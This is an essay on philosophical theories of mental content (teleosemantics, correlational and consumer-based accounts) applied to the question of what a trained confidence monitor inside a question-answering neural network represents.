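# What a trained self-monitor represents: a state, its vehicle, its content or a proxy

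## What a self-monitor is and four things its signal could mean

A self-monitor is a component of a system whose signal varies with some other state of that system and is used by the system. People seem to have something of the kind in the feeling of being sure or unsure of a name, which affects whether they say it aloud. An artificial neural network, a large collection of numerical units with adjustable connections, can also acquire one through training. Training changes the connections little by little to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. If a component that responds to the network's own states happens to lower the loss, training tends to keep it.

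A warning lamp on a dashboard stands for low oil pressure because an engineer decided that it would. Nobody makes that decision for a trained self-monitor, so the meaning of its signal, if it has one, has to come from how the monitor arose and how it works. Philosophers have argued over the same difficulty in animals since the 1970s, mostly using simple examples such as a frog catching flies. One large family of answers, teleosemantics, derives a signal's meaning from the job for which evolution or learning kept it.

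### The basic terms

A representation is an internal state that stands for something. When a rat runs a maze, for example, a pattern of firing in its brain may stand for the place where the cheese is. According to *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a representation can stand for part of the environment, another internal state, or something that does not exist, such as a unicorn.

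The vehicle is the physical or numerical pattern that represents something. In the rat it is the neurons' firing, and in a neural network it is usually an activation vector, a list of numbers giving the activity of a group of units. The content is what the vehicle conveys, and it determines when the representation is correct. For example, a belief that today is sunny is true if today is sunny and false otherwise. Different vehicles can have the same content, as "snow is white" and "la neige est blanche" do.

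A representation misrepresents when it is incorrect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and believes that there is a cat. Many philosophers treat the possibility of such mistakes as essential to representation. It is hard to see what would make a state correct if nothing could make it incorrect.

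A thing's selected function is the effect for which selection preserved things of its type. The pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin because past pineal glands did so and this helped their owners. A damaged gland that secretes none still has that function but fails to perform it. Teleosemantics uses this difference between what a thing is for and what it does to explain how a representation can be wrong. Some theorists also count learning as a kind of selection, which raises the question of whether network training qualifies.

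In the loosest usage, common in machine learning, a state represents anything it carries information about, so heart rate represents excitement. A signal's correlations are much easier to measure than its function, but Baker and colleagues give two reasons not to define representation by correlation alone. First, correlation gives no basis for calling a state mistaken. Someone wearing prism glasses that flip the visual image will reach left for an object on the right, yet their visual states carry just as much information about the object's position as anyone else's. Second, correlation gives a state too many contents. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one correlates with an edge in the image, with the boundary between two objects and with an element of texture, so it would represent all three at once.

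The same caution applies to states inside a language model. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a state is not about a representation just because the two vary together. They compare this to sentiment analysis, in which a model reads its own hidden states to sort reviews into favourable and unfavourable, yet no one concludes that it is introspecting on them.

### The frog

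Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959), in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, recorded from single fibres in a frog's optic nerve while using magnets to move objects in front of its eye. They report that a frog will starve among motionless food but will leap at anything the size of an insect or worm that moves like one. One group of fibres responded to small dark objects. These fibres did not fire when the experimenters waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the eye. They fired strongly when a fly-sized object moved across the photograph, and stopped firing when the object was stuck to the photograph and the two moved together.

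Philosophers have simplified this into a frog with one inner signal. Small, dark, moving things trigger the signal, which makes the frog's tongue shoot out. Flies trigger it, but so does a pellet from an air gun. What is the signal about?

On the crude causal theory, a signal's content is whatever causes it. Nobody holds this theory, but it shows the problem clearly. Flies and pellets both cause the frog's signal, so its content is "fly or pellet", and a frog that swallows a pellet has made no mistake. Anything else that sets off the signal is added to its content in the same way, so the signal can never be wrong. The disjunction problem is to explain why the signal means A when "A or B" fits its causes better. One reply appeals to selected function. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, notes that signals set off by pellets presumably did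 nothing for ancestral frogs, so the history that explains why frogs have the signal gives no reason to include pellets in its content.

The distality problem is to explain why a signal is about one link in a causal chain rather than another. A fly reflects light, the light makes a pattern on the retina, the pattern sends impulses down the optic nerve, and the signal follows. The retinal pattern is a nearer and steadier cause of the signal than the fly is, yet the signal is about the fly. Roche and Sober's *Disjunction and Distality* distinguishes this problem from the disjunction problem by timing. The rival contents in the disjunction problem, "fly" and "fly or pellet", hold at the same moment, whereas those in the distality problem come earlier or later in the chain.

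The retinal pattern, as the nearer link, also has a statistical advantage, because once it is given, the presence or absence of a fly makes no further difference to the probability of the signal. Roche and Sober examined eight theories that determine content from the probabilities linking causes and signals, together with 240 hybrids of them. Some of these theories can handle the disjunction problem and some the distality problem, but none can handle both. Adding selected function does not immediately remove the difficulty, since a visual system that has the function of responding to flies does so by responding to fly-shaped patterns on the retina, and responding to those patterns is also its function.

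Even if both problems were solved, and everyone agreed that the signal is about the thing in front of the frog and that the pellet was no part of the reason for having it, there would still be the question of how the signal represents that thing. Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* calls this the vertical problem and separates it from distality, using the example of a toad that hunts worms. All parties agree that the toad's signal is about the worm, but they disagree over whether it represents the worm as a worm, as an edible snack or as a small long thing moving lengthwise. The frog's signal could likewise mean "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing". A pellet makes the signal wrong if it means "fly" or "food", but not if it means "small dark moving thing". A nutritious beetle makes it wrong only if it means "fly".

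The philosopher Jerry Fodor sharpened the point by imagining a place where every fly is a small dark moving thing and every small dark moving thing is a fly. There are no pellets there for a disjunction to include, but the choice between "fly" and "small dark moving thing" is as open as before. Selection cannot separate the two properties, because a frog that snaps at one always snaps at the other. Two properties can easily coincide in the same way throughout a training set.

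### A monitor that decides whether to answer

Suppose a network answers factual questions. R is the answer it retrieves from what it has learned, such as "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia. M is a component whose signal is either on or off. When M is on, the network gives R as its answer, and when M is off, it outputs "I don't know". If the network retrieves nothing but must answer anyway, it guesses, and in this example its guesses are always wrong.

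The loss is 0 for a right answer, 1 for "I don't know" and 4 for a wrong answer. These losses match a scoring rule from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence above which the model should answer. At t = 0.75 the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 (the paper prints 2), and subtracting each score from 1 gives losses of 0, 1 and 4. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected loss of 4(1 − p), which is less than the loss of 1 for "I don't know" only when p is above 0.75.

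Now suppose the network is trained on 1,000 questions. In 600 of them, the question contains a common name, R holds an answer, the activation carrying that answer is strong, and the answer is true. The other 400 have none of these features. A network that always answers gets 400 wrong, for a total penalty of 1,600. One that never answers gets a penalty of 1 on every question, for a total of 1,000. If M fires on the 600, a network that answers exactly when M fires gets a total penalty of 400, all from the questions it doesn't answer. That is 600 less than the better of the two policies that ignore M, so training favors keeping the monitor.

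But which feature is M tracking? There are at least four candidates:

- the state: R holds an answer;
- the vehicle: the activation that carries R is strong;
- the content: what R conveys is true;
- a proxy: the question contains a common name.

Each of these picks out the same 600 questions. A monitor that tracked any one of them would be on and off for the same questions, so the network would give the same outputs and incur the same 400-point penalty. The loss therefore cannot favour one candidate over another.

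Proxies can also be downstream of the monitor. Each time M fires in training, the network answers and the marker accepts the answer, so M's firing correlates with the answer being marked right as reliably as with anything else. There is some reason to favor this candidate, because the loss is computed from the marks, and truth affects the loss only insofar as the marker has the facts right.

The frog's problems reappear here, though the match isn't exact. Whether M represents the name or the retrieved answer is a question of distality, because the name in the question triggers the retrieval, which triggers M. The choice between "R holds an answer" and "the activation is strong" looks more like Garson's question, because these are two properties of one event inside the network. The disjunction problem would arise with a content such as "an answer or a famous name". The remaining candidate,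 the truth of what R conveys, has no counterpart in the frog, because a fly isn't about anything. R is about something, so a monitor of R could concern either R itself or what R is about.

### Four cases that separate the candidates

New questions can separate features that occurred together in the training set. The first asks who taught Napoleon to ride. Napoleon's name is famous, but the network retrieves nothing. The second asks for the capital of Australia, and the network strongly retrieves "Sydney". The third asks the same question, but the network weakly retrieves "Canberra". The fourth asks for the birthplace of an obscure poet, and the network strongly retrieves the correct answer. Suppose that M fires in all four cases. The table shows whether that firing would be correct under each reading of M.

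| New case | State: R holds an answer | Vehicle: strong activation | Content: R is true | Upstream proxy: common name | Downstream proxy: will be marked right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous name, nothing retrieved | wrong | wrong | wrong | correct | wrong |
| False answer, strongly held | correct | correct | wrong | correct | wrong |
| True answer, weakly held | correct | wrong | correct | correct | correct |
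| Obscure name, true and strong answer | correct | correct | correct | wrong | correct |

No two of the first four readings agree in every row. The content reading and the downstream proxy agree in every row, so separating them takes a fifth case, a question whose answer key is wrong. If the key gives "Sydney" and R holds "Canberra", M's firing correctly indicates that R's content is true but wrongly predicts that the answer will be marked correct.

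Including questions like the first four in the training set would have broken the tie. With one of each, the added loss would be 2 for a monitor that fired exactly on true answers, 5 for one that fired on any retrieved answer, 6 for one that fired on strong activation, and 9 for one that fired on common names. But this doesn't help determine what M means after a training run that contained none of these questions. The comparison also makes the first monitor look more achievable than it is. The network has no direct contact with Australia, so M can track the truth only through some internal cue that tends to go with it, and activation strength is an obvious one.

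The table shows when M would be correct, not when it would fire. Singh and colleagues make a related point about experiments in which researchers add a vector to a model's activations and ask whether the model notices. Suppose the intervention raises an activation's norm (its overall size), and a unit sensitive to size makes the model report that its activations have changed. That unit could represent the intervention or just a large activation. To distinguish these, they propose testing a large activation without an intervention and an intervention without a large activation. The Napoleon question and the obscure poet are the corresponding test cases for names and answers.

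Such tests show what sets a signal off. Whether they are also enough to establish what the signal means depends on one's theory of meaning. If M fires at the Napoleon question, one can say that M means "common name" and was right, or that M means "R holds an answer" and was wrong. The frog and the pellet allow the same two readings. Singh and colleagues treat their tests as evidence that could still be overturned. They also count as evidence whether later processes use the signal as information about the model's own processing, for instance to hedge an answer.

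### Three ways of representing the content

The content column is ambiguous because "M represents the content of R" can mean three things, which are easier to tell apart in people. Suppose Joan's brother hears that she believes there is a cat in the garden. He may come to believe that there is a cat in the garden, that Joan believes there is one, or that Joan is right. If the animal is a fox, the first and third beliefs are false and the second is true. If there is a cat but Joan never formed any belief about it, the first is true and the other two are false.

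The first way is for M to have the same content as R. For example, a later layer may copy "Canberra" forward. R causes the copy, but the copy is about Australia, so it is no more a monitor than R is. The second way is for M to represent that R has a certain content. If M represents that R holds "Sydney", M is correct when R does hold "Sydney", whatever the capital is. The third way is for M to represent that R is accurate, which is the reading used in the table. Only the second and third are metarepresentations, meaning representations whose correctness depends on the content of another representation. On the vehicle reading, M is about R but is not a metarepresentation, because it represents R only as a pattern of a certain strength and would apply equally to a pattern that meant nothing.

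M's signal is only on or off, so it can't repeat "Canberra", which rules out the first way. It also can't specify which answer R holds, so the second way reduces to "R holds some answer", the state reading. The third way remains possible, perhaps in a weaker form. Since the gate ought to open above a probability of three quarters, the signal might mean only that R is probably accurate. Firing at a strongly held "Sydney" then need not be an error, provided that answers held so strongly are usually true.

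Correlations separate these three poorly. In *Can Informational Theories account for Metarepresentation?*, Sebastián and Artiga discuss a theory on which a state represents whatever it correlates with best, judged by comparing probabilities in both directions. They imagine a first-order state that stands for red things and a monitor that fires only when that state is active enough to be reliable. This stricter standard can make the monitor a better sign of red things than the state it monitors. They also suppose that some feature that often accompanies red things can set off the monitor directly, even when the first-order state has missed the red thing. The theory can then class the monitor as another detector of red. The famous name could likewise set off M when retrieval has failed.

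The theory also errs in the opposite direction, since on it an ordinary perception of a moving red ball can count as a representation of the perceiver's own brain states. The visual system builds its representation of the ball from separate representations of colour and motion. These are nearer causes than the ball, so they predict the combined state at least as well as the ball does. Sebastián and Artiga suggest that selected function might help, since some brain structures may exist because they indicate internal states and others because they indicate things outside. But they acknowledge that one still has to explain why a given structure has the function of carrying information about the outside world rather than about another representation, and that if a notion of function is exact enough to do that, the correlations may add little.

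## The view that a monitor represents what it was selected to respond to

The theory on which a state represents whatever it correlates with best comes from a 2001 paper by Usher. Its trouble with self-monitors explains much of the appeal of selected function. Write P(A | B) for the probability of A given B. As Sebastián and Artiga reconstruct the theory, an internal state X represents a thing S when it meets two conditions:

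- the cause condition: P(X | S) > P(X | S′) for every rival thing S′;
- the sign condition: P(S | X) > P(S | X′) for every rival state X′ in the same system.

Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, illustrate this with a group of neurons that fires mostly at dogs but sometimes at wolves and fat cats. Dogs are more likely than anything else to set it off, so they meet the cause condition. A second group fires at all mammals. Even if dogs excite it more than other mammals do, its firing is weaker evidence of a dog than the first group's, so it does not represent dogs. When a wolf sets off the first group, that firing is an error, which the crude causal theory could not allow.

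Sebastián and Artiga gave an earlier version of their argument in *Information and Metacognition*. In a published reply, the philosopher Rosa Cao objects that Usher meant the conditions as separate accounts of two kinds of content. Sebastián and Artiga answer that their cases count against either condition on its own.

### When the nearer cause wins

Take the perception of a moving red ball, which on this theory can come out as a representation of the brain states that produced it. A short calculation shows why. Let W be the ball, R the intermediate state that the ball produces, and M the final state, and suppose that W affects M only through R. Then

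P(M | W) = Σ P(M | r) × P(r | W),

where the sum runs over every form r that R can take. This is a weighted average, and an average cannot exceed its largest item. Suppose the ball makes R strongly active 80% of the time and weakly active the other 20%, and that M follows strong activity 90% of the time and weak activity 40%. M then follows the ball 80% of the time (0.72 + 0.08), which is less than the 90% for strong activity. Some intermediate state always does at least as well as the ball, so if intermediate states count as rivals, the ball can never meet the cause condition.

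Sebastián and Artiga base this step on the data processing inequality, a theorem about chains in which X affects Z only through Y. It implies that X and Z share no more information than X and Y do. They use it to show that the intermediate state is at least as good a sign of the ball as the final state is. The cause condition instead compares the ball and the intermediate state as predictors of the final state. The theorem covers this comparison too, because it also holds when the chain is read backwards. But it concerns averages over all the states each link might be in, so nothing follows from it about a particular pair of states. In the example, weak activity predicts M only 40% of the time, half as often as the ball does, and the chain still obeys the theorem. The averaging argument gives a weaker result, that at least one intermediate state predicts M at least as well as the ball does,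 and the objection requires only this.

The choice of intermediate state matters. Sebastián and Artiga first chose the state that represents motion. The philosopher Dan Ryder pointed out that green things move too, so the motion state often occurs without the red-ball state and predicts it less well than a red ball does. The motion and colour states together predict the red-ball state better than the ball does, and Sebastián and Artiga adopted this correction.

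Cao's main objection concerns perceptual constancy, the ability to keep perceiving the same property while the stimulation changes. A ball looks red in both sunlight and lamplight, although the light reaching the eye differs and so do the early brain states. Cao infers that the final state correlates better with the ball than with any one early state. This is true in the sense that when the final state occurs, a red ball is usually present, while the sunlight state is present only some of the time. But neither of Usher's conditions uses that comparison. The cause condition uses the probability of the final state given each candidate, and if the ball produces the final state 80% of the time overall, at least one early state must produce it 80% of the time or more.

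Sebastián and Artiga reply to Cao differently. They combine the early states into one disjunctive candidate, "sunlight state or lamplight state", and say that it predicts the final state at least as well as the ball does. This is usually true, but the disjunction can be a worse predictor than the ball if the lamplight state rarely leads to the final state and mostly arises from things other than red balls. The sunlight state alone would then be the best predictor.

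Eliasmith, who holds a similar theory, anticipated the problem and added an exclusion. On his account, the referent of a state is the set of causes on which it depends most, excluding any that "fall under the computational description", meaning any linked to the state by a step in the brain's own processing. Activity in the primary visual cortex depends heavily on activity in the thalamus, which sends it signals, but because the two are computationally related, the cortex does not represent the thalamus.

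Sebastián and Artiga find it ad hoc to bar a state from representing states it is computationally related to. They object that, on many accounts of computation, one has to know what states represent before one can say what a system computes, so the exclusion presupposes the contents it is supposed to settle. They also object that it excludes too much. Some theories of consciousness hold that a person consciously sees red only if one brain state represents another. Such theories may be false, but a definition of representation shouldn't refute them. The exclusion would also prevent a trained self-monitor from representing the state it monitors, since the monitor takes its input from that state and is computationally related to it by construction.

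### When the monitor comes out as a detector

Whether the theory makes the opposite error, and counts a monitor as another detector of red, depends on the numbers assumed. In Sebastián and Artiga's example, the first-order state, R, fires in response to 60% of red things and 15% of pink ones, and the monitor, M, has a threshold of 0.8. They conclude that M is a better sign of red than R.

The example doesn't establish this as it stands. The 60% is the chance that R fires given a red thing, but the sign condition requires the chance that there is a red thing given that R fires. The second chance depends on how common red things are, which they don't give. The threshold can't be a chance of firing given a red thing either, because R cannot be strongly active at 80% of red things if it is active at only 60% of them.

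The claim about signs holds once we supply the missing numbers. Suppose there are 10,000 occasions, of which 2,000 involve something pink. R fires at 60% of red things, 15% of pink things and 5% of everything else. M, which fires only when R is strongly active, fires at 40%, 2.5% and 1% respectively.

| | 2,000 red things | 200 red things |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of red when R fires | 0.67 | 0.15 |
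| Chance of red when M fires | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| Chance that M fires, given red | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Chance that M fires, given that R fires | 0.51 | 0.26 |

M is the better sign of red in both columns. When red things are common, though, R predicts M better than red does (0.51 against 0.40), so red fails the cause condition. When they are rare, red predicts M better than R does, so M counts as a detector of red. The columns differ only in how common red things are. Artiga and Sebastián make a similar complaint about the theory in general, that one could change what a frog's state means by killing some bees.

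Sebastián and Artiga thought such a result would need the second causal path to M, the cue that accompanies red things and triggers M directly. That path can also produce the result. Suppose there are 1,000 occasions, 400 of them with something red. The cue accompanies every red thing and appears on 100 other occasions. R fires at 320 of the red things and on 160 other occasions, none of which involve the cue. M fires half the time when only one of R and the cue is present, three quarters of the time when both are, and never when neither is. It then fires at 70% of red things, on 67% of the occasions when R fires and on 66% of those with the cue. M is also a slightly better sign of red than R, since something red is present on 68% of the occasions when M fires and 67% of those when R fires. These differences are small, and the example would fail if R fired only at red things, because nothing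 could then be a better sign of red than R.

But the averaging argument also applies here. In the table, strong activity in R predicts M with certainty. In the example with the cue, R and the cue together predict M 75% of the time, more often than red does. Sebastián and Artiga allowed joint states as rivals in the case of the ball, so they can hardly exclude them here. If all such states compete, the theory errs only towards the near end of the chain.

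Their central objection still holds. In the chain from W to R to M, M might be a monitor of R or a later copy with the same content as R. The probabilities can be identical in both cases, so a theory based on them alone cannot distinguish the two. Cao suspects that the monitor example begs the question, because if something red is M's best predictor, one needs an independent reason to call M a monitor. Sebastián and Artiga reply that cognitive science already relies on the distinction between monitors and copies, since a creature that represents its own perceptions can do different things from one that represents only the world.

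### Functions of indicating and of responding

Artiga and Sebastián's dronefly case suggests that correlation alone doesn't determine what a state represents. Droneflies are harmless but look like honeybees. Suppose that each insect sets off a predator's alarm state 60% of the time and that there are six droneflies for every four bees. Neither insect meets the cause condition, since both are equally likely to set off the alarm, and most alarms are false. Yet the predator avoids both insects, which makes sense only if the alarm means something like "bee". The natural explanation is that predators came to have the alarm because of bees.

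The philosopher Fred Dretske made this kind of history part of his theory in 1986. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he defined a state as indicating a condition when the condition obtains and, given suitable background circumstances, the state's occurrence makes it certain. A state therefore cannot indicate a condition that does not obtain. But it can have the function of indicating a condition and fail to indicate it, so Dretske proposed that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating.

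He tested the idea on ocean bacteria that need oxygen-free water. Internal magnets guide them along the earth's magnetic field, down into oxygen-free sediment. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. In that case the internal magnets misrepresent something if their function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local field. Selection favoured indicating both, since the bacteria found the sediment by following the field.

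Dretske answered that such a simple creature has no determinate contents, but that a more flexible one may. Suppose a kangaroo rat can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound. Its snake state is not specifically about the sight, because the sound also triggers it. But the state could still be about "the sight or the sound", so Dretske also required that the animal be able to learn new signs, such as a smell. Then there is no fixed list of nearby triggers for the state to be about, and the snake is what the triggers have in common. Philosophers still dispute whether learning removes the difficulty.

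Karen Neander's theory is based on responding rather than indicating. A system responds to something when that thing causes it to do something, and a perceptual state represents whatever the system has the function of responding to by producing that state. Her main example is the toad's midbrain. Balthazar's *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics* describes her test for which property of a worm excites the relevant cells. A worm-shaped piece of cardboard moving the same way would also excite them, but food of another shape would not. The cells therefore respond to small, long things moving lengthwise, not to food. Selection may have preserved the cells because such things were usually food, but it cannot have preserved a sensitivity to food that toads never had.

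The cells also respond to the pattern that the worm casts on the retina, so the view has to explain why they represent the worm and not the pattern. Neander's solution is that the toad responds to the worm by responding to the pattern, but not the other way round. When a system responds to one thing by responding to another in this way, its state represents the first.

Collier (2018), in *Seeing Past Causes*, prefers functions of covarying to functions of responding. On this view, a state represents whatever it has the function of occurring together with, whether or not that thing causes it, so the toad's cells represent both the worm-like shape and prey. Collier welcomes this double content because the shape explains how the toad's vision works and prey explains why snapping is appropriate.

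### Constancy as a reply, and Garson's objection

Neander's asymmetry may make perceptual states represent causes that are too distant. Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, imagines insects that turn red when they eat potassium, and toads that need potassium and so evolved to hunt red insects. These toads respond to potassium by responding to redness, so by her asymmetry their perceptual state should represent potassium, although Neander wants perception to represent surface features.

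Schulte appeals to constancy instead. A toad's cells fire at a worm-like thing one centimetre high whether it is far away and takes up 2 degrees of the toad's visual field or close by and takes up 32. These cases have an object of that size in common, but no single retinal image. Schulte concludes that a perceptual state has distal content only if a constancy mechanism produces it, and adds two rules to settle the remaining ambiguities. The state represents the most natural, or least disjunctive, of its normal causes, which excludes "this image or that image or that one". If several causes are equally natural, it represents the nearest of them, which excludes potassium.

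Garson objects that constancy adds nothing to Dretske's account. The constancy argument works because many different inputs lead to one state, which is equally true of a rat that can see or hear a snake. Schulte restricts the argument to inputs within a single sense but doesn't justify the restriction. One could reply that he offers a theory of perceptual states only, but Garson thinks a more general theory is better if it explains the same cases. Garson also considers the preference for natural causes a stipulation designed to get the right answer, whereas Dretske merely points out that some animals can learn new signs. Garson treats the potassium case as an instance of the vertical problem, a question about which property of the insect the state represents, and not as a problem of distality.

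Balthazar raises a different difficulty. A capacity for constancy does not help if the animals' ancestors never needed it. If the light never varied while the visual system was evolving, the same pattern of light accompanied the object every time, and was as much a normal cause of the state as the object was. Constancy therefore helps only if conditions varied during selection and the mechanism coped with the variation.

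Even then, something nearby may have stayed the same. Balthazar describes a simple visual system that treats the brightest region in view as white. A white surface that reflects all the light and a grey one that reflects half are side by side under light of strength 6, so they send 6 and 3 units to the eye. When the light drops to 3, they send 3 and 1.5, and the white surface still looks white because it is still the brightest. But "brightest region" describes the light reaching the eye, so if the light changes to 3 on the white surface and 9 on the grey one, the eye gets 3 and 4.5, and the grey surface looks white. Every correct perception of white involved both a white surface and a brightest region, so selection favoured responding to either. Schulte's preference for the least disjunctive cause does not obviously help, because "brightest region" is one property, not a list.

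### What the question-answering monitor responds to

These theories are about animals, but *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) applies selected function to language models, arguing that training selects weights (the strengths of a network's connections) much as evolution selects traits. The function of a set of weights is then its role in lowering the loss. The monitor that decides whether a network answers a question has a function in this sense, because training kept it for lowering the loss.

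Neander's test can decide among candidates that the loss does not distinguish, because it depends on how the monitor works. Suppose that M adds up the activity of the units that carry the retrieved answer, R, and fires when the total passes a threshold. M would then fire if the activity were strong but carried no answer, and would not fire if the units carried an answer only weakly. M therefore responds to strong activation, the vehicle. In another network with identical training results, M might take its input from the units that detect common names, and it would then represent common names. On this view, M could not represent that the answer is true, because it is sensitive only to such cues. Collier's version makes truth a possible content again, because strong activation and true answers occurred together on all 600 questions where M fired, and M may have been kept for covarying with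 both.

Neander's asymmetry complicates the verdict. Common names lead the network to retrieve answers, so M responds to a common name by responding to the activation that the name causes. The asymmetry would favour the name, as the farthest cause in that chain, over everything nearer. The name plays the role that potassium played in the earlier case. One can choose the nearest cause, which is the activation pattern, or the farthest, which is a proxy, but neither is the state that M seems to monitor.

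### An inner analogue of constancy

A network might carry the same answer in different ways. It might hold "Canberra" as one pattern of activity when asked for the capital of Australia in English, and as another when asked in French. The answer might also appear in an early layer for a familiar question and in a later one for a question that takes more steps. If M fires in all these cases, no single pattern is its normal cause. R holds an answer in all of them, so constancy could support the view that M represents this state rather than its vehicle.

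This stretches the original idea. Perceptual constancy picks out an object at some distance from the patterns it causes, whereas R and the pattern that carries it are in the same place at the same time. The argument applies here only because one state can have many vehicles, so a monitor can track the state while its vehicle changes.

Balthazar's point about history implies that if every answer in training had come as the same kind of pattern, M's later success with other patterns would not count towards its function. For M's function to cover different carriers of R, training would have had to include them, and M would have had to lower the loss by firing for all of them.

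The analogue of the brightest region is harder to deal with. M could fire for "Canberra" in English and French just because both patterns are large, and it would then pass a test for constancy while responding to size. Any component of a network computes its output from its inputs, so all its triggers meet some numerical condition, namely the one that makes it fire. If that condition were enough to make the content proximal, no detector could represent anything beyond its own inputs, and the toad's cells could not represent worms. A defender of distal content therefore has to explain why the condition doesn't count. Schulte could say that "R holds an answer" is a more natural property than an arbitrary condition on thousands of numbers, which is plausible when the condition is complicated but much less so when it is just size.

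Dretske's requirement gives a different result. During training, M can acquire new triggers as the network's ways of carrying answers change, much as the rat learns a new sign of the snake. Once the weights are fixed, M can acquire no more. Garson holds that the state's function is to respond to whatever the learning mechanism recruits, which would also cover a finished network. But the rat's learning recruits signs of snakes, whereas training recruits whatever lowers the loss, so Garson's account again doesn't decide between the candidates.

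Constancy alone is therefore not enough evidence for the state reading. M would have to fire for the same answer across patterns that differ in size as well as direction, and stay off for equally strong patterns that hold no answer. Even then, M would fire for the false answer "Sydney", so it would represent that there is an answer, not that the answer is true.

### The question again, at the level of function

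Sebastián and Artiga worry that selected function may not settle the original question, and M supports that worry. Training kept M because the network did better by answering when M fired. This explains M's survival equally well whether M's function is to track the network's answers or the facts about Australia that make them right.

Cao thinks that the needs of the system settle such cases. A creature's representations are about its surroundings when it has to fit its actions to them, and about its own states when it has to revise those states or limit their influence. M limits the influence of R, which favours the inner reading. But limiting that influence is useful only because R may be wrong about Australia, so M's usefulness depends on both R and Australia. Cao also mentions Shea's test for metarepresentation, which is based on which correlation contributes to the system's success.

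Cao would also accept that function might fix content with no role for correlation, since correlations would still help scientists work out functions, which are harder to observe. To find what could make functions specific enough, Sebastián and Artiga suggest looking at details of the selection process, or at the mechanism that sends or receives the signal. In the network, the receiving mechanism is the gate that releases the answer when M fires.

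## The view that the use of a signal fixes its meaning

Since 1984, the philosophers Ruth Millikan and David Papineau have both argued that a signal's meaning depends much less on what triggers it than on what the receiving mechanism does with it and when doing that is useful. Their approach gives the clearest reason to think that M's signal means that R is accurate.

Papineau (2016) sets out this view in *Teleosemantics*. A producer makes a signal, S, and a consumer responds to S with some behaviour, B. The consumer has the function of achieving some end, E, and B will achieve E if some condition, C, holds. The producer then has the function of making S when C holds, because this is how it helps the consumer. S represents C, and is true if C holds and false if it doesn't.

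### Alarm calls

Vervet monkeys in Kenya give different calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. In studies published in 1980, the biologists Seyfarth, Cheney and Marler played recordings of these calls to monkeys in the field. Withrington's *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication* reports that the monkeys ran into the trees at a leopard call, looked up and moved into cover at an eagle call, and searched the vegetation at a snake call. The caller is the producer, the hearer is the consumer, and the end is escape. Running up a tree helps against a leopard but makes the monkey easier for an eagle to catch, while leaving the trees for dense cover does the reverse. Running up a tree is therefore useful only when a leopard or something like it is near, and that is what the leopard call means.

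A call's usual causes can differ from its meaning. Papineau imagines that clouds and aeroplanes set off most of the monkeys' eagle calls. The monkeys might still benefit from keeping such an oversensitive system, since a false alarm only makes them look up, while a missed eagle may kill one of them. Only the few calls that coincided with an eagle ever helped them, so the call still means "eagle" and most calls are false. On the crude causal theory, the call would also mean clouds and aeroplanes.

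The scheme works the same way when producer and consumer are parts of one animal, such as the frog's visual system and the mechanism that shoots out its tongue. It also offers an answer to the distality problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, neither retinal images nor reflected light feed a frog, so a snap succeeds only if there is food in front of the frog.

Millikan puts more weight on history. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, explains that for Millikan a signal's content is whatever one must mention in the simplest explanation of how its past consumers performed their function. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving helped beavers in the past because danger was approaching, so the slap means that danger is approaching. Diving also required gravity, which might then seem to be part of the content. A common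 reply counts only conditions specific to the signal, which excludes gravity because it is present whether or not a beaver slaps the water.

Millikan (1995) argues in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that a simple signal of this kind has a second content, which directs the consumer. A leopard call would mean both that a leopard is near and that the hearers should climb a tree, and only the first of these can be true or false.

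### The monitor as an alarm call

Millikan and Papineau developed the theory for animals and people. Applying it to M again relies on the analogy between training and evolution. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* adds that both processes set a goal, which creates a difference between normal and abnormal pursuit of it.

The producer is then the mechanism that computes M from the network's activity, and the consumer is the gate. The gate responds to M by releasing R as the answer, and its function is to keep the loss low. Compared with saying "I don't know", releasing a right answer gives a loss that is 1 lower, and releasing a wrong one gives a loss that is 3 higher. Releasing R therefore serves the gate's function when R is right, so M means that R is accurate.

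This explains why M was worth having. Each of its 600 firings in training saved 1 because R was right. Neither strong activation nor a common name saved anything by itself, since a falsehood with either would have meant a loss of 3. Neander's test gave M a different content in each network, depending on the cue that triggered it. For a consumer theorist, M can mean "R is accurate" in two networks where different cues trigger it, because their gates use the signal in the same way.

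M can also be wrong. If M fires when the network strongly retrieves "Sydney", M is false, even if its trigger is normal. This could have happened only so often in training. A vervet's false alarm does little harm, but a false alarm from M does three times as much harm as a correct firing does good. If more than a quarter of the firings had released wrong answers, the network would have done better without M. After training this limit no longer applies, and M could be wrong every time.

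Some philosophers think this approach gives signals overly specific meanings. Withrington points out that vervets gained from climbing only when the leopard was hunting, so on this view the call should mean something like "leopard that is hungry or has cubs to feed". But vervets cannot tell a hungry leopard from a full one, and biologists take the call to mean just that a leopard is there. Withrington therefore also requires the content to be among the causes that normally make the sender signal.

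It is unclear whether M meets this requirement. Suppose people often wrote that Canberra is the capital of Australia because it is, and the network's "Canberra" is strong because the training text repeated this so often. Then the fact that Canberra is the capital is among the causes of M's firing. But M would have fired in the same way if the text had repeated a popular mistake, so it is hard to say that R's accuracy makes M fire.

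A consumer theorist can reply that a signal may mean something its producer cannot detect. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, distinguishes having content from being able to notice and repair a new error. A text-trained model may inherit the effects of other people's past corrections without being able to discover that a fact has since changed. Reynolds writes about whole systems rather than internal monitors, but the distinction also applies to M. If Australia moved its capital, the network would still retrieve "Canberra" and M would still fire. On the consumer theory, M would then be false, even though nothing in the network would detect the error.

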